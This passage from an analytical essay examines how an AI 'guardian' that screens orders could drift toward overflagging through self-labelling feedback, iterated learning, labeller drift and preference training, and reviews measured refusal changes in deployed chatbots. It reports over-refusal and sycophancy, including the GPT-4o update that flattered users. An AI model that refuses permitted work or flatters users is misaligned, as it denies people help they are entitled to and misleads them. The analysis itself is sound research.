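new s = (1 − a) × old s + 0.02

The threshold stops moving when the new shift equals the old one, which happens at

s = 0.02/a

| Share of fresh, correct labels | Shift after 10 rounds | Shift after 50 rounds | Final shift |
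|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 | No limit |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The guardian that screened 1,000 orders for laboratory supplies initially blocked 45 of the 900 harmless ones. If its threshold fell by 0.2 with no change in sensitivity, it would block about 67 of them. After 50 rounds with no fresh labels, it would block about 230. A small, steady supply of fresh, correct labels makes a large difference, but with only 1% the first ten rounds look almost the same as with none. An operator who checked early could easily conclude that 1% was enough or that no fresh labels were needed.

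The result depends on the errors all being in the same direction. If each round were equally likely to raise or lower the threshold by 0.02, the errors would partly cancel. With no fresh labels, the typical shift after 100 rounds would be about 0.2, compared with 2.0 when every error lowers the threshold. The fresh labels also have to cover borderline cases. Correctly labeling a pandemic plot as a threat and a paper order as harmless would not help keep the boundary in place.

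### Experiments with models that learn from their own output

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar result for a more realistic process. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k* more. Developers add both to the existing data and train a new model from scratch. If training on any such dataset changes some measure of bias by at most δ, the total change can never exceed

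δ × (m + k)/m

The share of fresh labels is m/(m + k), so this upper limit is δ/*a*, the same form as in the toy model. The actual change can be much smaller.

One test of the theory used a set of images in which half the pictures showed dogs. When models labelled 80% of the new images, the share that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. When models labelled 50%, it rose by 0.3 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed this shift.

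The results were very different for pictures of activities such as cooking, where people had labelled about 70% of the subjects as female. The first model, trained before any feedback, called 90% of them female. After sixteen more rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Having people supply the other half helped little, because the error in each round was so large that the upper limit was above 100%. Most of the increase came from the first round of training, and the feedback loop then added to it.

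The difference depends largely on how a model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto describe images of female health workers that don't show whether the worker is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose two-thirds of the labels say "nurse". If a model always gives the likelier answer, it will say "nurse" every time, and the next model will learn from labels that are almost all "nurse". If it instead says "nurse" two-thirds of the time, it will pass on the original proportions.

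The first kind of model makes a category more extreme, which can widen or narrow it. In the same experiment, the model labelled activities as male even more often when people had mostly labelled them that way. If a guardian's labels treated a certain kind of order as a threat 60% of the time, a successor that always gave the likelier answer would block all such orders, and at 40% it would block none. A guardian that blocked at random would avoid this problem, but few people would want one, so developers would need to record how uncertain each verdict was and train on that.

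### What a long chain of learners ends up believing

Research on how languages pass between generations offers a theory of where such chains end. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output and then produces the data for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of ideal learners who start with a prior (how plausible they find each possibility before seeing any data) and update it correctly. Such a chain converges to the prior, so what the first learner knew eventually disappears and the information comes to reflect "the minds of the learners".

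*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) illustrates this with Quenya, the elvish language that J. R. R. Tolkien invented. If rational English speakers taught Quenya to one another in sequence, they would eventually be teaching plain English.

This could affect a guardian's category. Suppose a guardian has either a narrow concept of catastrophe, with a 20% chance of labeling a borderline order a threat, or a broad one, with a 60% chance. Each new guardian starts with a 70% prior probability on the broad concept and sees one label from its predecessor.

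If the label is "threat", the chance of the broad concept becomes

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.875

If the label is "harmless", the chance that the concept is broad is about 0.54. Suppose the new guardian adopts each concept with the probability it has calculated. A narrow first guardian uses the label "threat" 20% of the time, so its successor is broad with probability 0.2 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.54, or about 61%. The figure rises to 69% in the next generation and then stays at about 70%, which is the prior. With a prior of 30%, the chain would have settled at 30%.

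More labels per generation would slow this down but wouldn't change the outcome. But if each guardian adopted the likelier concept, every guardian would have the broad concept after one generation, since 0.875 and 0.54 are both above one half. This is the same exaggeration as with the doctors and nurses.

People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) arranged people in chains, and each person learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship a chain began with, it moved within four generations towards a simple one in which both quantities rose together.

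The theory predicts widening only if a model's prior favours a broad concept of catastrophe. No known study has measured whether it does, but this should be possible. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) reveals the priors of language models using chains of this kind, with each answer becoming part of the next prompt. The paper also warns that neural networks are far from ideal learners and that a chain can degenerate into model collapse, in which successive models lose information about the original data.

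In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on language. They had two models with about 7 billion parameters each generate 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Rare expressions disappeared before common ones. The match between sentence structure and meaning improved for the first three generations, then fell below its starting level.

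This early improvement means that testing a guardian after only a few rounds could be misleading. The guardian's category would narrow if rare kinds of threat disappeared from its labels, but it would widen if the labels lost rare exceptions, such as a licensed laboratory that may handle a dangerous virus.

In another condition, Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that did best on tasks such as answering questions from the text. This preserved the structure, whereas keeping a random 70% didn't. An outside test of quality can therefore partly replace fresh data. Such a test is hard to find for a guardian, though, because it is rarely possible to tell whether a blocked order was part of a plot.

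Using another model as the test is also risky. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that when one model judges another and a third judges the judge, the chain can amplify a preference the models share, such as fluency over accuracy. The models could increasingly agree with one another while moving away from human judgement.

### People who learn from the model

The toy model assumes that fresh human labels are independent of the guardian. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives a reason to doubt this. In experiments with 1,401 people, interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased, and the effect was larger than when people interacted with each other. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and partly to how people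 perceive AI. Participants were often unaware of the influence.

Fresh labels correct the guardian's shift less if the labellers have adopted part of it themselves. Suppose 10% of labels are fresh and the labellers have adopted half of the shift. Their labels then correct it only half as much, and the threshold settles 0.4 below the correct one instead of 0.2. If the labellers adopted the whole shift, the threshold would keep falling without limit, even though every fresh label came from a person.

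Having a language model suggest labels for people to review is a common way to save money, but it could widen a category if the reviewers anchor on the suggestions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how people label hate speech, predicts that researchers will increasingly use this method, and adds that the design of the labelling task may affect how strongly people anchor. A guardian's developers could reduce the risk by having some people judge cases before they see the guardian's verdict.

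### Whether labellers' own standards shift

A model could also learn a wider category from human labels. Content moderators might widen their category of abuse as severe cases disappear from a platform, just as the Harvard students widened their category of blue when blue dots became rare. A model trained on the moderators' labels would then learn the wider category, even though nothing in its own learning process resembles concept creep.

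The best evidence on labelling rare items suggests that people often miss them, which would narrow a learned category rather than widen it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for blast cells in images of blood. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts, they missed 51% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies an error that most of the voters make.

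They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images each user saw came from a separate set, and users got feedback on their answers to those. When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, the combined answers of nine users missed 28% of the blasts in the unlabelled images. An image classifier trained on those answers missed 24%, so it reproduced most of the labellers' strictness about what counts as a blast. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, users and the classifiers trained on their answers missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms.

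These labellers had a hidden fact to discover, and they either knew how rare blasts were or got feedback, so their strictness fits the earlier experiments. Someone deciding whether a comment is abusive is usually closer to the position of the Harvard students. A guardian's training data includes both kinds of judgement, so labellers might become too strict about whether an order belongs to a plot and too lenient about whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe. No known study has followed people who label harmful content as it becomes rarer.

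Labellers' standards can also change because they learn more about the task. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift" among developers who graded the outputs of language models. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but seeing the outputs led them to revise the criteria. The paper suggests that people may have to regrade old outputs after revising their criteria, as teachers do when they adjust a marking scheme. This kind of change can improve the criteria, and people can record it because they make it knowingly.

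*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports a less deliberate change among people who labelled attempts at social influence. As they gained practice, between 40% and 47% of their written descriptions of intentions, reactions and consequences became broader, while about 30% didn't change in breadth. They also more often described consequences as possible instead of definite. The researchers interpret this as growing competence. In threat labelling, seeing more possible consequences could have the same result as lowering the threshold, though the two are different. For example, a chemistry course may look more dangerous to an annotator who can think of more ways it could go wrong.

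*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, contains a rare direct measurement of drift. Two annotators labelled text from research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". The researchers secretly repeated 80 items for each annotator. The first annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the second gave 67 the same label. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after an initial period. The second's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% of recent papers between two batches labelled on different days, but stayed level within each batch.

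A sudden jump between days looks more like a change of mood or standard than a gradual response to rarity. There are too few repeats to tell whether the second annotator's standard changed. Two items changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, but a real rise of this size would change only three or four items out of 80. Developers would need many more repeats, preferably of borderline cases, to detect a similar shift among a guardian's labellers.

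## What happens when feedback rewards caution

The third proposed route to a wider category of catastrophe is feedback. Developers usually train language models partly on people's preferences between answers, and a guardian AI could learn from its raters in the same way, as well as from labels. Because a missed plot is far worse than a blocked order, raters might prefer the verdict "threat" whenever a case is unclear, and training would then make the guardian give that verdict more often. How much a given preference changes behaviour can be partly worked out mathematically, but only evidence can show whether the people and programs that supply feedback prefer caution. Chatbot users mostly do not.

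### From preferences to behaviour

Suppose the guardian writes two verdicts on an order for enzymes, one calling it a threat and one calling it harmless, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until the gaps between them predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is

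chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

Two answers with equal scores would each win half the time. If raters choose "threat" over "harmless" 62% of the time, the "threat" answer's score ends up about 0.5 higher.

The guardian then writes answers to new cases, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about where this process ends if it runs to completion:

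new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) / Z

Here β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, relative to the penalty. Z is the average of exp(β × score) over the starting model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

From this they prove a theorem about any behaviour that can be scored within fixed limits. Let g be the score for the behaviour, for example 1 if an answer calls the case a threat and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for each case,

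average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(β × score)) / Z

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the covariance, Cov, is positive, meaning that among the starting model's own answers, those that show the behaviour tend to have a higher value of exp(β × score). Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

For a yes-or-no behaviour that the starting model shows with probability p, the formula becomes

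change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × score) among answers that show the behaviour and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and almost zero when the starting model is nearly certain. One round of training therefore mostly changes verdicts on borderline cases.

Average scores don't always predict whether training will make "threat" verdicts more or less common. Suppose raters choose "threat" answers over "harmless" ones 60% of the time, except that one "threat" answer in ten is so badly argued that 99% of raters reject it. "Threat" answers then score slightly lower on average than "harmless" ones, so very gentle training would make "threat" verdicts a little rarer. But with β = 1, training would almost eliminate the badly argued answers and raise the odds of a "threat" verdict by about 35%. Raters who mildly prefer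 alarms in general might therefore make them more common, even if they strongly reject a few absurd ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others.

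Picking the best of several answers differs from training, although a similar theorem covers it. The evidence from training itself came from a single model, which became more sycophantic after training on a reward model. But the test would be easy to adapt to a guardian. Before training it on a reward model, its developers could write 64 verdicts that call a chemistry course a threat and 64 that call it harmless, and check which set the reward model scores higher.

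### How a small preference for alarms could add up

Shapira and colleagues don't discuss threat verdicts or repeated rounds of training, so the following calculation extends their result and is not part of it. Suppose "threat" answers always score higher than "harmless" ones by the same amount, and that β times this amount is 0.5. If β is 1, this corresponds to raters who choose "threat" 62% of the time. Dividing the new probability of "threat" by the new probability of "harmless" removes Z, which leaves

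new odds of "threat" = old odds × exp(0.5)

Taking logarithms,

new log-odds = old log-odds + 0.5

If the guardian starts by flagging 5% of a certain kind of order, one round of training raises that rate to about 8%, because it raises the log-odds of a flag from about −2.94 to −2.44.

If each further round starts from the previous round's model, and the penalty applies to moving away from that model, each round adds another 0.5. After ten rounds, the guardian flags about 89% of these orders. If developers instead penalize moving away from the original model, at the same strength in every round, the second round has the same solution as the first, so the flag rate stays at about 8% however often they repeat the training.

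| Flag rate before training | After 1 round | After 10 rounds, each starting from the last model | After 10 rounds, each tied to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 13% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 8% | 89% | 8% |
| 50% | 62% | 99% | 62% |

In the first round, the borderline orders in the bottom row move most, by 12 percentage points. Orders that the guardian almost never flagged hardly change at first, but after ten chained rounds it flags about one in eight of them.

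In signal detection terms, adding a constant to the log-odds is roughly the same as lowering the threshold without changing sensitivity. The guardian would also catch more real plots. If it originally flagged a real plot 80% of the time, it would flag it 87% of the time after one round and almost 100% after ten.

The chained guardian ends up flagging 99% of the borderline orders, even though its raters chose "threat" only 62% of the time. Raters compare two verdicts on a single order and can't see how many orders the guardian now blocks, so their comparisons alone might never correct the overflagging. The calculation assumes that the preference for "threat" stays constant. That preference could shrink if raters heard about the growing number of blocks, or if the guardian's reasons became less convincing as it flagged milder cases.

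Real training probably falls between the two extremes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models by training a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then on a mixture of reward signals. Returning to a base model is like the tied case, but ideal answers written by an existing model could carry over part of an earlier shift. If half of the shift carried over each time, the total shift would settle at 1.0 and the flag rate would rise from 5% to about 12.5%. If nine-tenths carried over, the flag rate would approach 89%. The same arithmetic applies to a guardian retrained partly on its own labels.

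Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Developers subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with the user. In the example above, the equivalent penalty would exactly cancel the advantage of "threat" answers. The sycophancy penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is known to be wrong, so the guardian's equivalent would apply only to orders known to be harmless. Its developers could use old cases with settled labels, but for new kinds of order they would first have to do the guardian's own task of deciding which are harmless.

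### What chatbot users reward

A chatbot's refusal is the closest everyday counterpart to a guardian's "threat" verdict, and several studies have measured how users react to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest, separating ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, such as "I do not have access to real time data".

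Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied the rest. Ordinary answers won 36%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. Technical refusals did better than ethical ones, winning 16% overall, so users seem to object to the moral judgement as well as to the missing answer.

Users were only a little more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was clearly harmful. They won 11% of comparisons when an automatic filter had flagged the request and 7% when it hadn't. They won 15 to 17% when the filter had flagged the request as hateful or illicit. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to requests the filter had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably false alarms, and users were right to dislike them.

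Voting takes little effort, so votes may exaggerate how much people care. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured whether users kept talking after a refusal. Because models choose their words with some randomness, the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing such conversations separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request, since people who make risky requests are less likely to continue anyway. For one older model, Koala-13b, the gap in continuation between refused and answered users was 21 percentage points before accounting for the request and about 3 points after.

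Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Thirteen pairings of a model and a collection had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these pairings and had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smaller for two later versions.

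However, users who keep talking don't necessarily approve of the response. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal retried or escalated the request. The conversations came from research-related sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Even so, a company that builds a product on a chatbot has a commercial reason to want fewer refusals.

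People seem to dislike refusals even when the alternative is a bad answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers that contained made-up information than with refusals. Explaining a refusal made it considerably more acceptable.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the user's motive affects how people rate responses. Its 480 American participants read requests along with an assigned motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or finding jokes to offend people with, then rated ready-made responses ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. Full answers got the best ratings whatever the motive. The most popular kind of refusal was a partial answer, which gave general information but nothing the user could act on. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat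 refusal. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it.

If a guardian learned from the people whose orders it judged, their feedback would tend to narrow its category of catastrophe. A student whose chemistry course it blocked and a plotter whose order it blocked would both rate it badly. This feedback would correct false alarms but also encourage misses.

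### User approval in a deployed model

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode fits the theorem, because if users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up more often than other answers, adding their ratings to the reward strengthens its correlation with agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation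 an early assessment, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. Test users can't provide an independent check if they reward the same fault that the training did. Similarly, a guardian's operators could approve a version with a wider category of catastrophe because they share the preference that widened it.

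Sycophancy could also widen a category directly, even if nobody favoured caution for its own sake. A sycophantic model would tend to agree with an official who was already suspicious of an order, and the official might then rate its verdict highly. The same tendency would narrow the category if officials thought most alarms were foolish.

### What reward models and AI judges reward

Developers now often use AI models to judge other models' answers in testing and training. The judge didn't make the request, so a refusal doesn't frustrate it as it does a user.

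Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had judged. The models chose ethical refusals much more often than users did. The difference didn't extend to technical refusals in the same way, so a greater tolerance of unhelpful answers doesn't fully explain it. Pasch suggests that developers' safety training taught the models to treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour, but couldn't check this without access to that training.

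The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formula to these results. They are a rough extrapolation, because the calculation leaves out ties and treats the ratio of wins to losses as a constant difference in score, with β = 1.

| Who judged | Ethical refusals won | Ethical refusals lost | Change in log-odds of refusing | A 5% refusal rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | −1.85 | 0.8% |
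| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | −0.48 | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | −0.76 | 2.4% |

On average, even the AI judges preferred answers over refusals. Replacing users with either judge would slow the fall in refusals but not reverse it. The judges may still have preferred refusals for particular kinds of request, though, and a guardian's category could widen for those kinds alone.

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score the same range of responses that people had rated. For requests that looked harmless, most of the models scored full answers highest when the stated motive was innocent and refusals highest when it was malicious. Partial answers, the kind of refusal people liked best, often got the lowest scores. For requests that looked harmful, the models' scores disagreed, and two models scored full answers highest regardless of motive.

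Refusing someone who admits to a malicious motive is usually right, so these scores don't show a general bias towards caution. But plotters rarely state their motives, so a guardian would have to judge from cues in the order. If a reward model gave higher scores to "threat" verdicts whenever an order sounded suspicious, it would strengthen the guardian's reliance on those cues. Training on refusals can have the same effect.

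In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from an AI judge's preferences. They trained copies of Gemma-4-12B on 443 pairs of answers, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge chose the better answer in each pair for some copies, while fixed rules chose it for others based on features such as whether the request asked for actionable steps. The same language model judged the answers and identified the features the rules used.

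The researchers then tested the copies on 1,319 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Those that had learned from the judge refused 45.6% on average, and those that had learned from the rules refused 40.5%. The model had refused 45.2% before this training, so the AI judge's feedback didn't detectably widen its refusals. Both kinds of copy refused about 85% of toxic requests. This was one exploratory experiment with a single model, and the researchers had selected the pairs using the rules, so it can't show how AI judges affect training in general.

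Developers can also change the balance on purpose. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria. They built a reward from 89 of these, each with an adjustable weight, and used it to choose the answers on which they trained three models. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. A guardian's developers would similarly have to choose how much weight to give misses and false alarms. If they set an explicit weight and the category widened as a result, they could at least find the cause and reverse it.

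A preference hidden in the raters' choices is harder to find. When Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on preferences with a gender bias, the models largely copied it. A reward built from separate criteria passed on much less of the bias to the model trained with it. The researchers didn't test a bias towards caution, but an ordinary reward model could plausibly copy that too.

### Who might reward caution

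Feedback is most likely to reward caution when it comes from people who would be blamed for missing a danger but wouldn't be harmed by a false alarm. Paid safety raters are one such group, since they don't need the answers they reject. Anthropic gave an example in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a training method that replaces human judgements of harmfulness with an AI's. Its earlier assistant had often refused to answer controversial questions, and the company attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This resembles the way a category of catastrophe might widen, because a preference that made sense for harmful requests led to refusals of merely controversial ones. However, the evidence is a developer's explanation of its own model, not a controlled comparison.

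Operators have mixed incentives. A company that could be sued over an attack, but not over a refusal that wastes a student's afternoon, has a reason to prefer refusing. But refusals also drive some users away, according to Kireyev's results. A guardian run by governments would have no customers to lose, so it would lack one of the main pressures against over-refusal in chatbots.

The officials in charge of a guardian would also have to consider how the public would judge them. A missed catastrophe has identifiable victims, whereas the harm from a false alarm may be a discovery that nobody makes. This suggests that misses would attract more blame, but people have been punished for both errors. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed more than 300 people. An appeal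 court cleared the scientists two years later. In 1976, the United States vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare nerve disorder, and the head of the agency that had recommended the programme lost his job. Two cases can't show which error people generally punish more, but the second suggests that false alarms don't always go unpunished. However, that false alarm was public and had identifiable victims, unlike a quietly blocked order for enzymes.

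If missing a threat does more harm than raising a false alarm, a low threshold can be justified from the start, so even a strong and consistent preference for avoiding misses wouldn't necessarily cause drift. The category would keep widening only if each round of training rewarded "threat" verdicts beyond the point that this difference in harm justifies. This could happen if raters ignored how cautious the guardian already was when they compared verdicts, or if they became more fearful after a near miss.

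Who submits the cases may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy grows faster when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs. Similarly, a security officer might refer suspicious orders to a guardian and then rate its verdicts. The officer would mostly be rating cases they already suspected, so "threat" would usually be the verdict that agreed with them. Having the verdicts rated by someone who didn't know who had referred the order or why would remove that source of bias.

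## What has moved or held the categories of deployed systems

The calculations and experiments so far describe how a category could move. Records of deployed systems show how often refusals have actually changed, but these records are short and mostly concern chatbots.

### Tracking the same questions over time

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system that gives language models the same tasks every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues, mostly from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. AI Watchman asks each model to repeat each page and records whether the model refuses. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that flags harmful text.

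The table gives the results for summer 2025. A page counts as inconsistent if the system refused or flagged it in some rounds but not in others.

| System | Pages refused or flagged | Inconsistent pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.6% |

GPT-5 refused about a third as many pages as GPT-4.1, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. But about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited page length as a reason, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5, so the fall may have little to do with what the models treated as harmful. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages.

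A stable category isn't necessarily a good one. The moderation filter's behaviour changed only when OpenAI published an update, but the filter was too broad, flagging 2.4% of a collection of encyclopedia pages. About four-fifths of its flags were for violence, including one on a page that described the car accident in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died. DeepSeek's refusals were also steady, and it refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

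### Two unannounced rises

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. The same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced any policy change on abortion.

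These percentages come from very few pages. GPT-5's rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-4.1's 30% came from three. No topic had more than ten pages, so the rise for Israel came from four at most.

Chance is a serious problem with numbers this small, because AI Watchman asks about each page only once per round. If an unchanging model had an even chance of refusing each of ten pages, the number it refused would differ by two or more between successive rounds about half the time. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some of the requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusal of that page.

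The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase. The repeated requests are strong evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but nobody had made 100 requests in August for comparison. The researchers estimated that running every model once a week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating the requests to measure chance variation could multiply that cost by a hundred.

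*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5's refusals about abortion returned to their earlier level a week later. Metaxa helped build AI Watchman. A widening that built up through retraining or feedback wouldn't normally disappear within a week, so chance or a temporary change to a rule or filter is a more likely explanation. The August 2026 article still relies on the 2025 episodes and doesn't report a longer series of results.

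### Drift or decision

AI Watchman uses a fixed version of every page, so a rise in refusals can't come from a change in the pages. But outsiders can't easily tell the other causes apart. Since use alone doesn't change a model's weights, a lasting rise usually starts with something the company did. The company might have decided to restrict a topic, or it might have retrained the model for some other purpose and widened the category by accident, which would be drift.

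A hosting company may even replace a model with a different one under the same name. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that in January 2026 Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Together AI had announced the change publicly, but a program still using the old name would have received no warning.

A lower threshold for refusing should have added refusals on many subjects, so the rises in refusals on Israel and abortion look more like the result of new rules. However, retraining on many new examples about one subject could have the same effect.

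Someone inside the company could check the training data and the model's instructions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation include "embedded evaluators", and Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has begun working with some. An earlier essay by Amodei described them as having access similar to employees'. They could find out whether anyone had decided on a change, which outsiders can't establish by asking repeated questions.

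A single audit provides even less evidence about drift. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) asked models to write flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive governments and 14% of those about permissive ones. That gap may be a form of over-breadth, but one measurement can't show whether it is growing.

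### Narrowing a category on purpose

Companies have also deliberately reduced what their models refuse. OpenAI's earlier models learned to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, in which the model has to consider whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for example, can get a general overview instead of a refusal.

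Two reward models score each answer during training, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a chemistry question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.4 for safety. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, so training favours the partial answer. If the full answer also scored 1 for safety, its reward would be 1 and training would favour it instead.

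A bare refusal earns little in either case, so this reward encourages less needless caution. But it works only as well as the safety score. If the model that supplies this score began to rate harmless answers as unsafe, the model being trained would learn the same error.

OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or trained on safe completions. The safe-completion version was safer on requests whose purpose was unclear, and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's more helpful 30% of the time. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two were equally safe, and the safe-completion version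 scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

With safe completions, OpenAI's models refuse fewer requests outright but withhold some details they used to give. When a user asked how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, the older model o3 gave full technical details, but it refused when the user worded the same request slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the first wording and suggested safer sources of help.

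This also makes change harder to measure. Dai and colleagues didn't count it as a refusal when GPT-5 offered a summary or left out parts of a page. An audit that counts only outright refusals could make the category look narrower when the model has just changed how it declines.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also warns against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms. But a company can state such a rule and still run a filter that blocks harmless work.

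### Filters on biology requests

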